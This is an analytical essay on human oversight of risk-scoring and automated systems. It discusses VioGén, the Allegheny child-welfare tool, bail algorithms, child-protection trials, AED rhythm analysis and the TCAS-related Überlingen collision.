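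The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. In an earlier version that Eticas describes, the total could in theory range from 0 to about 77. A total of up to 9.35 meant no appreciable risk, and anything above 45.28 meant extreme risk. The designers chose the cut-offs to put few dangerous cases at the lowest level and most serious cases above the medium threshold, and to match the number of cases at each level to the resources available for protection. A woman's risk level therefore depends partly on how many officers Spain has to protect women, and a larger police force might have justified lower cut-offs.

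Since 2019 a second calculation, the H scale, has assessed the risk of homicide. In the 2020 version it rechecked cases that the first calculation had placed in the bottom three levels and automatically moved some of them up. Homicide is very hard to predict because it is rare. Eticas gives the scale's specificity as 60%, which means that it flags about 40% of cases that do not end in a killing. About 0.03% of the women in VioGén have later been killed. Even if the scale flagged every one of them, only about one flagged case in 1,300 would end in homicide.

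The current rules, in force since 30 June 2025, have four levels. Each level carries mandatory police measures in addition to those of the levels below it. These are the main ones:

| Level | Protection for the woman | Measures concerning the man | Time limit for later reassessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Advice, a 24-hour police number, contact in person or by phone | A request to hand over any licensed weapons | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
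| Medium | A personal interview, occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's school | Periodic checks that he is obeying court measures | 30 days |
| High | Discussion of a move to another address if police have not found the man | Frequent random surveillance, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Officers with her permanently until he is no longer an imminent threat | Intensive monitoring of his movements | 72 hours |

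A small difference in the total can thus have large consequences. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who reported threats from her ex-partner in January 2025. VioGén rated her risk as medium, so a follow-up was due within 30 days. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested the ex-partner. If VioGén had rated her risk as high, an officer would have followed up within a week, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

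The 2025 redesign abolished the lowest of five risk levels, "no apreciado" (no appreciable risk). Women at that level received the same police measures as anyone else who reports a crime, plus a review every three months and protection if they needed it, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial*. Now no woman who reports violence can be officially assessed as facing no appreciable risk. It is less clear how much extra protection this brings, because the measures for the new low level begin with the same advice and assistance any other citizen would get.

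Other changes in the redesign are meant to improve the information. Officers have up to 72 hours to complete the form again before the final version goes to the court, which should reduce the number of "don't know" answers. They must also tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which may help her notice if something is missing.

### Officers may raise a score but not lower it

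The 2025 rules let officers change the software's result only by raising it, when evidence not captured by the form suggests that the woman needs more protection. The same limit applies to later reassessments. The 2020 manual also mentions only upward corrections, and Eticas states that officers cannot lower the score. The result is therefore advisory when an officer thinks a woman is in more danger than the software calculated, but authoritative when the officer thinks she is in less.

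The default is also clear. The software assigns a level automatically, and that level stands unless an officer raises it.

A woman's level can still fall, but only if the answers on the form change. Officers may complete the form again with better information before they send it to the court, or a reassessment may find, for example, that the man has moved away. An officer who accepts the answers but thinks the level is too high has no formal way to lower it.

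Officers can raise a woman's risk score, but this protects her only if they do it. Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, went to the police in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and about a month later he killed her. In 2020, according to the New York Times, her family won a verdict against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately and protect her. *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, by Estévez Mendoza, starts from a September 2020 ruling, probably in the same case, in which the Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish national court, ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation for a calculation error.

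A one-way override, which lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it, makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. But when a woman's level is too high, officers cannot correct it, and she uses patrols that another woman might need more.

### Does VioGén protect women?

The government reports that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and the ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women. But there is no comparison group to show how much of the fall, if any, is due to VioGén. Spanish courts, laws and public attitudes also changed over those years, and it would be unethical to withhold protection from some women to measure its effect. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told the New York Times that VioGén's effectiveness remains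 unclear.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the levels carry information about danger. About 8% of women with a negligible rating reported further harm, compared with 14% of women with a low rating. A standard form can also help an inexperienced officer on a night shift to ask about things he might not have thought of, such as suicide threats. According to the BBC, even critics of VioGén agree that a standardised response makes sense.

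The best-known evidence against VioGén is a New York Times analysis of Spanish judicial reports on 98 women who had a VioGén score and had been killed by 2022. Of these, 55 (56%) had a negligible or low rating, but so do most women in the system. Eticas reports that these two levels held 94% of active cases in 2015 and 87% in 2021. If the ratings had no predictive value, about nine in ten of the victims should have come from those levels. The other 43 victims came from the top three levels, which held only 6 to 13% of active cases, so women at those levels were very roughly five to thirteen times as likely to be killed, despite the extra protection. The comparison is crude because the deaths span more than a decade. The ministry adds that some of the killings took place over a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner.

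The ranking works better than the headline suggests, but more than half of the victims were in the groups that received the least protection. Both facts matter to an officer deciding how far to trust a low score.

The same argument recurred in 2026, with smaller numbers. Men killed eight women who were their partners or former partners in the Madrid region in 2025, and four of the eight were in VioGén with a low rating. A regional minister said that "the algorithms of the system do not work" (Infobae, 2026). Four deaths are too few to support such a general conclusion, particularly when low ratings are so common. The regional government's figures on resources are more informative. Only 132 of Madrid's 12,851 active cases, about 1%, had a high or extreme rating, and the region had on average one protection officer for every 100 women. A better algorithm might change which women receive protection,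 but with so few officers, the police could not give many more women the measures that high and extreme ratings require.

A low score can also influence people who never see the form. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk low, and police accepted the result. A few days later she obtained a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored, according to family and friends. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report.

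That score may have been based on poor information. Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview, and neighbours who had heard her screams told the New York Times that police never interviewed them. Their accounts might have led the officer to answer the form differently or raise the result. Without them, he had little evidence to justify overriding the software. Another woman, Luz, withheld information from local police out of fear and shame and repeatedly received a low rating. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme and police guarded her round the clock.

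Judges are supposed to provide a separate check, but they see the score too. The judge who refused González Escarraman a restraining order cited her score, along with her husband's lack of a criminal record. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that VioGén is only one of the things she considers and that she sometimes grants orders to women with negligible or low ratings. If a judge relies heavily on the score, the court adds little as a check, because one mistake on the form can mislead both the officer and the judge.

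### What 95% agreement does and doesn't prove

Critics often cite the 95% of cases in which officers keep VioGén's result as proof that Spanish police defer to the software. Eticas concludes from this figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and hand their judgement over to the system. Officials gave the figure to the New York Times in 2024, but the BBC traces it to a 2014 study, done before the ministry revised the form in 2016, added the H scale in 2019 and abolished a level in 2025.

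Even a current agreement rate would not show how well people check a system's advice. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 60 wrong. If people override it 50 times, they agree with it in 95% of cases, whether they choose those 50 cases very well or no better than chance.

| | Well-aimed overrides | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 95% | 95% |
| System errors corrected | 50 | 3 |
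| Correct results overturned | 0 | 47 |
| Errors remaining | 10 | 104 |

About 3 of the 50 random overrides correct an error, because 6% of all the results are wrong. The other 47 turn a right answer into a wrong one, so these people do worse than if they had accepted everything, which would have left 60 errors. The people in the first column remove five-sixths of the errors. An outsider who knows only the agreement rate cannot tell the two groups apart.

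Very high agreement limits how many errors overrides can correct. At 95% agreement, people override the system in 50 of 1,000 cases, so if it made 60 errors, at least 10 would remain. If it made 300 errors, at least 250 would remain, and it would be fair to say that people were not checking enough. Interpreting an agreement rate therefore requires knowing how often the system is wrong and how often the overrides are right.

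VioGén's rate is even harder to interpret because of the one-way override. Officers who think a score is too high have to keep it, so they count as agreeing. Under the 2025 rules, an officer can also respond to a score that seems too low by adding protective measures without changing the level, which would count as agreement too. Officers also choose the answers on the form, so the result they accept already reflects some of their own judgement. The cases of Hemid and González Escarraman suggest that some officers and courts have relied on VioGén too heavily, but we can't tell from the 95% figure how common this is. Medina told the BBC that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool, because the studies haven't been done.

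### When the displayed score was wrong

A direct test would be to show people wrong scores and see whether they follow them. Something close to this happened with real cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, because of a software fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the result.

Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that draws on government records and displays a score from 1 to 20. One part of the tool estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home, and another estimates the risk of a further report. The staff member sees the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating. Disagreeing with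 a high score therefore took extra work, which is one of the pressures towards drift.

The fault made some database searches wrongly return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what each score should have been. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to allow a comparison. The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out cases in which staff had no choice, such as those where the law requires an investigation.

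The tool changed which reports staff investigated. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%, presumably because the county had a limited number of investigators. But among cases whose recalculated score would have made an investigation "mandatory", the share rose from 58% to 71%.

Yet staff did not simply follow the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results suggest they were right, since more than half of the investigated families with a falsely low score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. In the most serious cases, staff were about as likely to investigate when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct, so its influence, in the sense used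 earlier, was close to zero.

Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They overrode the "mandatory" label in 34% of all cases that carried it and in 43% of cases that carried it by mistake, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They still investigated the other 57% of families who should not have had the label. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that staff noticed overestimates. One reason may be that an unnecessary investigation seems a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

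The comparison has weaknesses. The recalculated score is a better estimate of risk but still an estimate, and some of the differences arose because information about the adults in a case changed later. Investigations of the most serious cases increased after the tool was introduced, but puzzlingly, the increase seems to have included cases with falsely low scores. The tool may have prompted staff to look more closely at all records, or something else may have changed at the same time.

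De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff heard the call themselves, and they had both the access and the time to look up the original records, where the correct information was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. The tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have decided that they did not need to open the records.

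The result refutes the claim that people given a score will inevitably end up following it, but not the weaker claim that drift is likely when nobody works to prevent it. The hotline staff had a strong reason to trust the tool, because it was usually right, and the county had made it harder to disagree with high scores. They still corrected many of its worst mistakes. However, the study covered only the first 17 months, when everyone trained under the old system still remembered it, and drift may take longer. A tired officer with a hundred cases and an incomplete interview also has few of the advantages the hotline staff had. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would have caught the same errors.

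## What a person needs in order to override a system

Staff on the Allegheny County hotline caught many wrong scores because they could open the original records and had time to read them. A dispatcher without that access and time may have the same formal right to override a system but little chance of using it well. Timing also matters because some harms are complete before anyone can object.

### Veto, abort and reversal

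A veto stops an action before it begins, an abort stops it partway through, and a reversal undoes it afterwards. Suppose software proposes sending the last free ambulance to a caller with a mild complaint. If the dispatcher vetoes the proposal, the crew stays available and she loses only the time she spent checking. If she aborts the journey after four minutes, the crew may be four minutes further from the patient who needs it next. She can still reverse the decision by reassigning the crew after it arrives, but another patient may already have died waiting.

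| Override | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | All the harm the action would do | Harm from the delay while someone checks |
| Abort | Whatever has not happened yet | Lost minutes, a door that police have already forced |
| Reversal | Harm that continues, such as detention or a false police record | Death, injury, days already spent in a cell |

Reversing a decision later helps more in courts than in ambulance control. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bail system in Utah where a judge makes the first decision from paper files and a later hearing can change it. A defendant whom the first judge wrongly kept in jail can then go home, but the hearing can't restore the days or a job lost in the meantime.

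If the system wrongly does nothing, the dispatcher has to act herself while the patient can still be saved, for example by sending a crew to a call that the software ranked last.

### Six conditions

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an account by Sterz and colleagues in which an overseer needs four things to be effective: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person may lack), and the motivation to do the job properly. For someone on shift in an emergency service, this means six practical conditions: time, evidence from outside the system, competence, permission, a working control, and no penalty for using it.

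A person needs evidence that does not come from the system, and this need is easy to overlook. If a dispatcher checks a call's priority against a transcript from the same software, both may be wrong. The Utah judges had no live hearing and no statement from the defendant or any lawyer. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in some cases, a risk score calculated from age and criminal history. The officer's one-sided statement was therefore their main source of facts that the score left out.

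Competence means knowing how to do the job without the tool and where the tool tends to fail. Permission to override has to be clear before the shift starts. When Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight template on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. A "cancel" button is useless if the message takes five minutes to reach the crew or if the button stops working when the network fails.

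Penalties for overriding a system can be informal. Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant reoffends. A judge who departs from the recommendation loses that protection. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The effect faded soon after the vote, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have made the judges more compliant without improving their decisions.

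An override can fail if any one of the six conditions is missing. If each condition held on 90% of calls, independently of the others, all six would hold on only 53% of calls (0.9⁶). In practice, the conditions probably fail together on the busiest nights.

### When review becomes nominal

Time is the easiest condition to check in advance:

minutes available per alert = 60 × number of reviewers ÷ alerts per hour

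If a proper check takes longer than the time available, some alerts will go through with a partial check or none. A reviewer who does nothing but check alerts, at an average of three minutes each, can handle 20 an hour only if they arrive at regular intervals and every check takes the same time. When alerts arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others, a queue forms well before the rate reaches 20 an hour. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a check begins as b ÷ (1 − b) × 3 minutes, where b is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

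| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 40 | 200% | Grows until the alerts slow down |

If one reviewer can properly check 20 alerts an hour and 19 arrive each hour, the centre could truthfully report that a human reviews every alert, yet the average patient would wait almost an hour for the review. If 40 arrive each hour, the reviewer can check half of them properly or give each one half the time it needs. With a second reviewer, both would be working at their limit, so the centre would need at least three.

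The workload depends heavily on how often the system produces something to check. A centre that takes 100 calls an hour would get about one alert an hour from the illustrative detector described earlier, which would take about three minutes to check. If software instead proposed a priority for every call, checks of the same length would take 300 minutes an hour, enough to occupy five reviewers without breaks. Few centres that buy software because they are short of staff could spare five people. Staff can realistically review rare alerts, but if a centre promises that they will review every output, they will often do so in name only.

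Faas and colleagues gave four groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline grades. An emergency service could do the same, provided it acknowledges that the other outputs take effect unchecked.

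Even with enough staff, a person can't check a system's decision if the veto period is too short. A dispatcher who has 20 seconds to cancel an ambulance cannot complete a three-minute check, even with no other work. A pilot has only seconds to respond to a collision-avoidance command.

### Do people improve on the system's decisions?

A person who meets all six conditions can still make things worse by overriding a correct output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

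| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, then, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment with three tasks, AI alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people alone with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people's overrides lowered accuracy by four points. The AI also scored 73% on bird photographs, but people scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

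The negative figure comes from a demanding comparison, with whichever does better alone, the person or the software. A service can choose the better one only after it has tested both, and where the law requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is with people alone. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and some tasks, such as sorting pictures of birds, don't involve questioning a frightened caller. Still, the pattern undermines the common assumption that a human check can only add safety. If the software is much better than its reviewers at some type of call, their overrides may lead to deaths.

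### Judges who depart from risk scores

Bail decisions provide better evidence about professionals at work. A judge decides whether a defendant may go free before trial, often with a score that estimates the risk of a missed court date or a new offence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges often overrode recommendations based on such scores.

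Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, and the outcomes of those cases help to estimate how similar defendants would behave. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate skill at judging risk from a preference for leniency. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for instance, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

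Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random. Overall, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have found its best judges by counting overrides.

More and less skilled judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, and much of what the less skilled judges used was noise. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also tended to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

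In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge was given the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score calculated from age and criminal history, for a random selection of cases. It came with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail, a deposit that a defendant must pay to go free. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. When the judge didn't see the PSA, their decisions differed from its recommendations in 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but made the decisions no more accurate. If the court had followed the PSA in every case, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with some signs that the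 PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it classed as risky.

Part of the conflict between the two places comes from the method. In the Dane County cases without the PSA, it would have recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. The PSA may have ranked defendants reasonably well but used too strict a threshold. Angelova and colleagues removed this problem by holding the release rate fixed. An override can therefore be right because the system misjudged the case or because its designers set the threshold badly, and only the first kind requires the person to predict better than the system.

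Imai and colleagues give another reason to depart from a risk score. The score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but the judge needs to know whether intervention would help. Among defendants with the same high score, cash bail might prevent a crime by one, make no difference to another, and be counterproductive for a third. An ambulance dispatcher faces the same problem when a patient is certain to die, or to recover, whatever the dispatcher does.

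In the Utah trial by Imai and colleagues, which covered 9,855 cases, judges were harsher than the PSA. They imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of cases when they could not see the recommendation and 46.1% when they could. Whether that change was an improvement depended on how heavily the researchers weighted new crimes and needless bail. The more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked. For some combinations of weights, it was unclear from the data whether decisions were better with or without the PSA.

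These studies cover too few places to show whether judges in general are better or worse than scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Child-protection trials

Trials in child protection have had more encouraging results, and they measured harm to children directly or indirectly. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where teams of about six social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a removal-risk score similar to Allegheny County's. Workers did not have to consult or follow the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

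Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, among children whose teams had access to the score. The overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams picked out children in greater danger at every level of the score, rather than simply investigating more children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest they spent more effort on the current allegation and on which adult had custody, presumably because the score had already summarised the family's history.

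*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) has since reported a second trial, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The score seems to have worked more directly in this trial, by drawing attention to the cases it ranked highest.

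In both trials staff kept their discretion, and outcomes improved. But neither trial included a group of cases in which staff had to follow the score, so the improvements show the value of the tool combined with discretion, not the value of the overrides. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the best that the algorithm could have done alone. The teams compared favourably with it, though the estimate was imprecise. The teams had some minutes for each case and usually met the next weekday morning, whereas a dispatcher has to decide while the caller is on the line.

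### Overrides in one direction only

The case for a one-way override like VioGén's depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Suppose that leaving someone in danger without protection is k times as bad as protecting someone who is safe. If p is the chance that this person is in danger, protection is worthwhile when p × k is greater than 1 − p, that is, when

p > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

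With k at 20, the threshold is 4.8%. So an officer should lower a level only when more than 95% sure that the woman is safe, but should raise one on much weaker evidence.

This supports a stricter standard for lowering a risk level, but does not by itself support a ban on lowering it. A ban makes sense if officers cannot reliably recognise the safe cases, or if workload or disbelief of victims would lead them to lower levels for bad reasons. Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges override no better than at random is a serious argument for a ban. A ban is also easy to audit, and it prevents officers from wrongly lowering a level, a mistake that cannot be undone if the woman is killed.

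The formula leaves out shortages of police protection. If a police force can protect 100 women at the high level and officers raise 30 more to that level, each woman gets on average about three-quarters of the intended protection. Under a one-way rule, officers also have little reason to examine a high score they cannot lower, so scores that are too high may go unnoticed for years.

Grimon and Mills tested something close to a one-way rule by estimating what would have happened if teams had been required to investigate every child above a certain score. They concluded that this requirement was unlikely to help, because the workers had identified children with high scores who later came to little harm. In Dane County, when the judge saw the PSA, the decision was more lenient than its recommendation in 162 cases and harsher in 70. A rule that allowed only harsher departures would have blocked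 the 162 more lenient decisions, and probably increased needless bail without a clear gain in safety.

People may end up overriding a system in only one direction, even when no rule requires it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend a departure from the algorithm with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Officers may have to answer for a crime committed by someone they recommended releasing, but they are rarely asked about a needless detention.

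On this evidence, I think a total ban on lowering a level is usually too strict. Letting an officer lower it with a colleague's agreement and a written reason would keep most of the protection, as long as the centre allows time for both steps.

### Design measures

Explanations are the most popular remedy for careless review, but the evidence for them is disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. These findings are about explanations in general, and some kinds may work better. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial knew what the algorithm included and left out, which may have helped them see where their own knowledge was useful.

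Four other measures have a plausible rationale, but emergency services would need to test them before relying on them.

One safeguard is to have the call-taker record her own priority before she sees the software's. This keeps her first judgement independent, and any disagreement is visible without her having to raise it. The centre also gets a record of how accurate she is alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest it needs. However, this step adds a few seconds to every call, and a rushed call-taker might enter anything just to see the software's answer.

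A second reader helps only if the two readers work independently. Suppose each catches 80% of the system's errors. Together they would catch 96%, because the second would miss only 20% of the errors the first missed. But if the first catches only 60% because someone else will check, and the second catches only 50% because they trust the first, together they catch 80%, the same as one careful reader working alone. Hiding the first reader's decision from the second would reduce this problem.

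Forced pauses stop people from accepting an output instantly, but they supply no new evidence. A 20-second pause on each of 100 outputs an hour would take about 33 minutes of staff time. During a cardiac arrest, a pause could do more harm than the error it was meant to prevent. It is easier to justify before police arrest a suspect who is not about to flee or hurt anyone.

Planted errors are mistakes that a centre inserts deliberately to see whether staff notice them. They make checking more rewarding, because a dispatcher might meet one serious error in 50 suggestions instead of one in 500. The centre can also use them to measure whether the override works. If staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably within about 8 points of 80%. If they catch 8 of 10, it could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so a small exercise proves little. The centre should plant the errors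 in recorded calls, since a missed one on a live call could kill somebody, and it should include correct outputs to count how often staff override those.

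## Systems that are allowed to act on their own

Pilots who are 35 seconds from a collision don't have time for a three-minute check. In a few emergencies of this kind, regulators already let authoritative systems make the decision. A public defibrillator determines whether a collapsed person can receive an electric shock, a collision-avoidance computer orders airline pilots to climb or descend, and seismometers can stop a high-speed train.

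Most of these devices apply fixed rules that engineers wrote, such as a minimum voltage or a number of seconds. They do not learn from data, so they are not AI in the usual modern sense, and their record is mainly evidence about simple automation.

### Defibrillators

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The cause is often ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle only quivers, or ventricular tachycardia, in which the heart beats too fast to fill. An electric shock can end either rhythm and let a normal one return. A shock does not help in asystole, when the heart has no electrical activity. An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device that lets someone with no medical training give the shock.

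The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the AED records the heart's electrical signal as an electrocardiogram (ECG). Everyone stops touching the patient for a few seconds while the software analyses the signal, because movement distorts it. If the software detects a shockable rhythm, the AED charges. Some models then prompt the rescuer to press a button to deliver the shock, and others give a warning and deliver it automatically. If the software detects any other rhythm, a recorded voice tells the rescuer to continue chest compressions. The AED usually checks the rhythm again after two minutes.

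The American Heart Association sets accuracy goals for this analysis. In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) tested one model against these goals, using recordings from 285 patients of the Paris Fire Brigade. Three emergency physicians classified each rhythm from the ECGs. Some of the authors worked for the manufacturer, which is a reason for caution.

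| Rhythm | How the physicians recognised it | Right decision | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic waves above 200 microvolts | Shock | Over 90% | 657 of 692 (94.9%) |
| Normal rhythm | Normal heartbeat | No shock | Over 99% | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Asystole | Waves below 100 microvolts for over 4 seconds | No shock | Over 95% | 617 of 619 (99.7%) |
| Other organised rhythms | For example, a slow or irregular beat | No shock | Over 95% | 1,077 of 1,085 (99.3%) |

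The AED recommended 667 shocks in these cases, and 657 of them were right, a positive predictive value of 98.5%. The illustrative call detector described earlier had similar sensitivity and specificity, but its predictive value was only 8.7% because the emergency it looked for was much rarer. Fibrillation was present in 29% of the Paris analyses, because rescuers attach an AED only to people who have collapsed and the study included only patients whose first rhythm was shockable. The predictive value stays high even when shockable rhythms are less common. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest, they made up 85 of 1,600 recordings. The software missed nine of them and wrongly flagged three of the other recordings, so 76 of its 79 recommendations to shock were right.

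The Paris model also analysed the rhythm during chest compressions, when the signal is poor. This first analysis wrongly flagged 117 of 1,465 rhythms that did not need a shock. The AED then had the rescuers pause, recorded five seconds of clean signal and corrected all but three of these errors. Such false alarms interrupted compressions for a median of 10 seconds. The second check worked because it used better evidence than the first. A dispatcher who rereads the software's own transcript has no better evidence than the software had.

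A lay rescuer normally cannot order a shock that the AED withholds, because the shock button works only after the software has found a shockable rhythm. The rescuer has no evidence for overruling the software, since patients in fibrillation and in asystole look the same from the outside. A frightened relative might well want to try a shock anyway, but a useless shock would interrupt the compressions, and a shock to a beating heart could cause fibrillation. On models with a button, the rescuer can still hold back a recommended shock, for example because someone is touching the patient. Hospital staff and paramedics who can read an ECG use manual defibrillators, so the restriction is justified by the lay rescuer's inability to read one.

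Because of the restriction, no bystander could have corrected the nine missed rhythms in children. AEDs also occasionally shock when they should not. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest whose device misclassified a disturbance in the upper chambers of his heart as ventricular fibrillation. The device's voltage threshold was lower than that of other models. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this error outside hospital.

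Machine learning may eventually replace the fixed rules. Didon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had studied it extensively for analysis during compressions, but that there was no evidence of its use in AEDs. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* tested a neural network on recorded signals. Compressions cut a commercial algorithm's sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation to 72%, and one version of the network raised it to 94%. That version correctly classified 98.8% of normal rhythms, just short of the required 99%. Manufacturers have to meet a published standard whatever method they use.

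### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how many seconds remain until each one is at its closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the thresholds above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds, TCAS issues a traffic advisory so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb, climb". The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Each crew should start climbing or descending within five seconds, without asking the controller first.

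A resolution advisory is an order, despite its name. Fixed logic, not AI, generates it, and on most aircraft the pilots carry it out by hand. But in 2002, not all pilots had learned to treat it as an order.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working at two screens ten feet apart, and his visual collision alert and telephones were out of service.

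| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend, and the Boeing crew obeyed |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 19 | He told them the other aircraft was on their right, but it was on their left |
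| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their descent by radio while he was busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The commander replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

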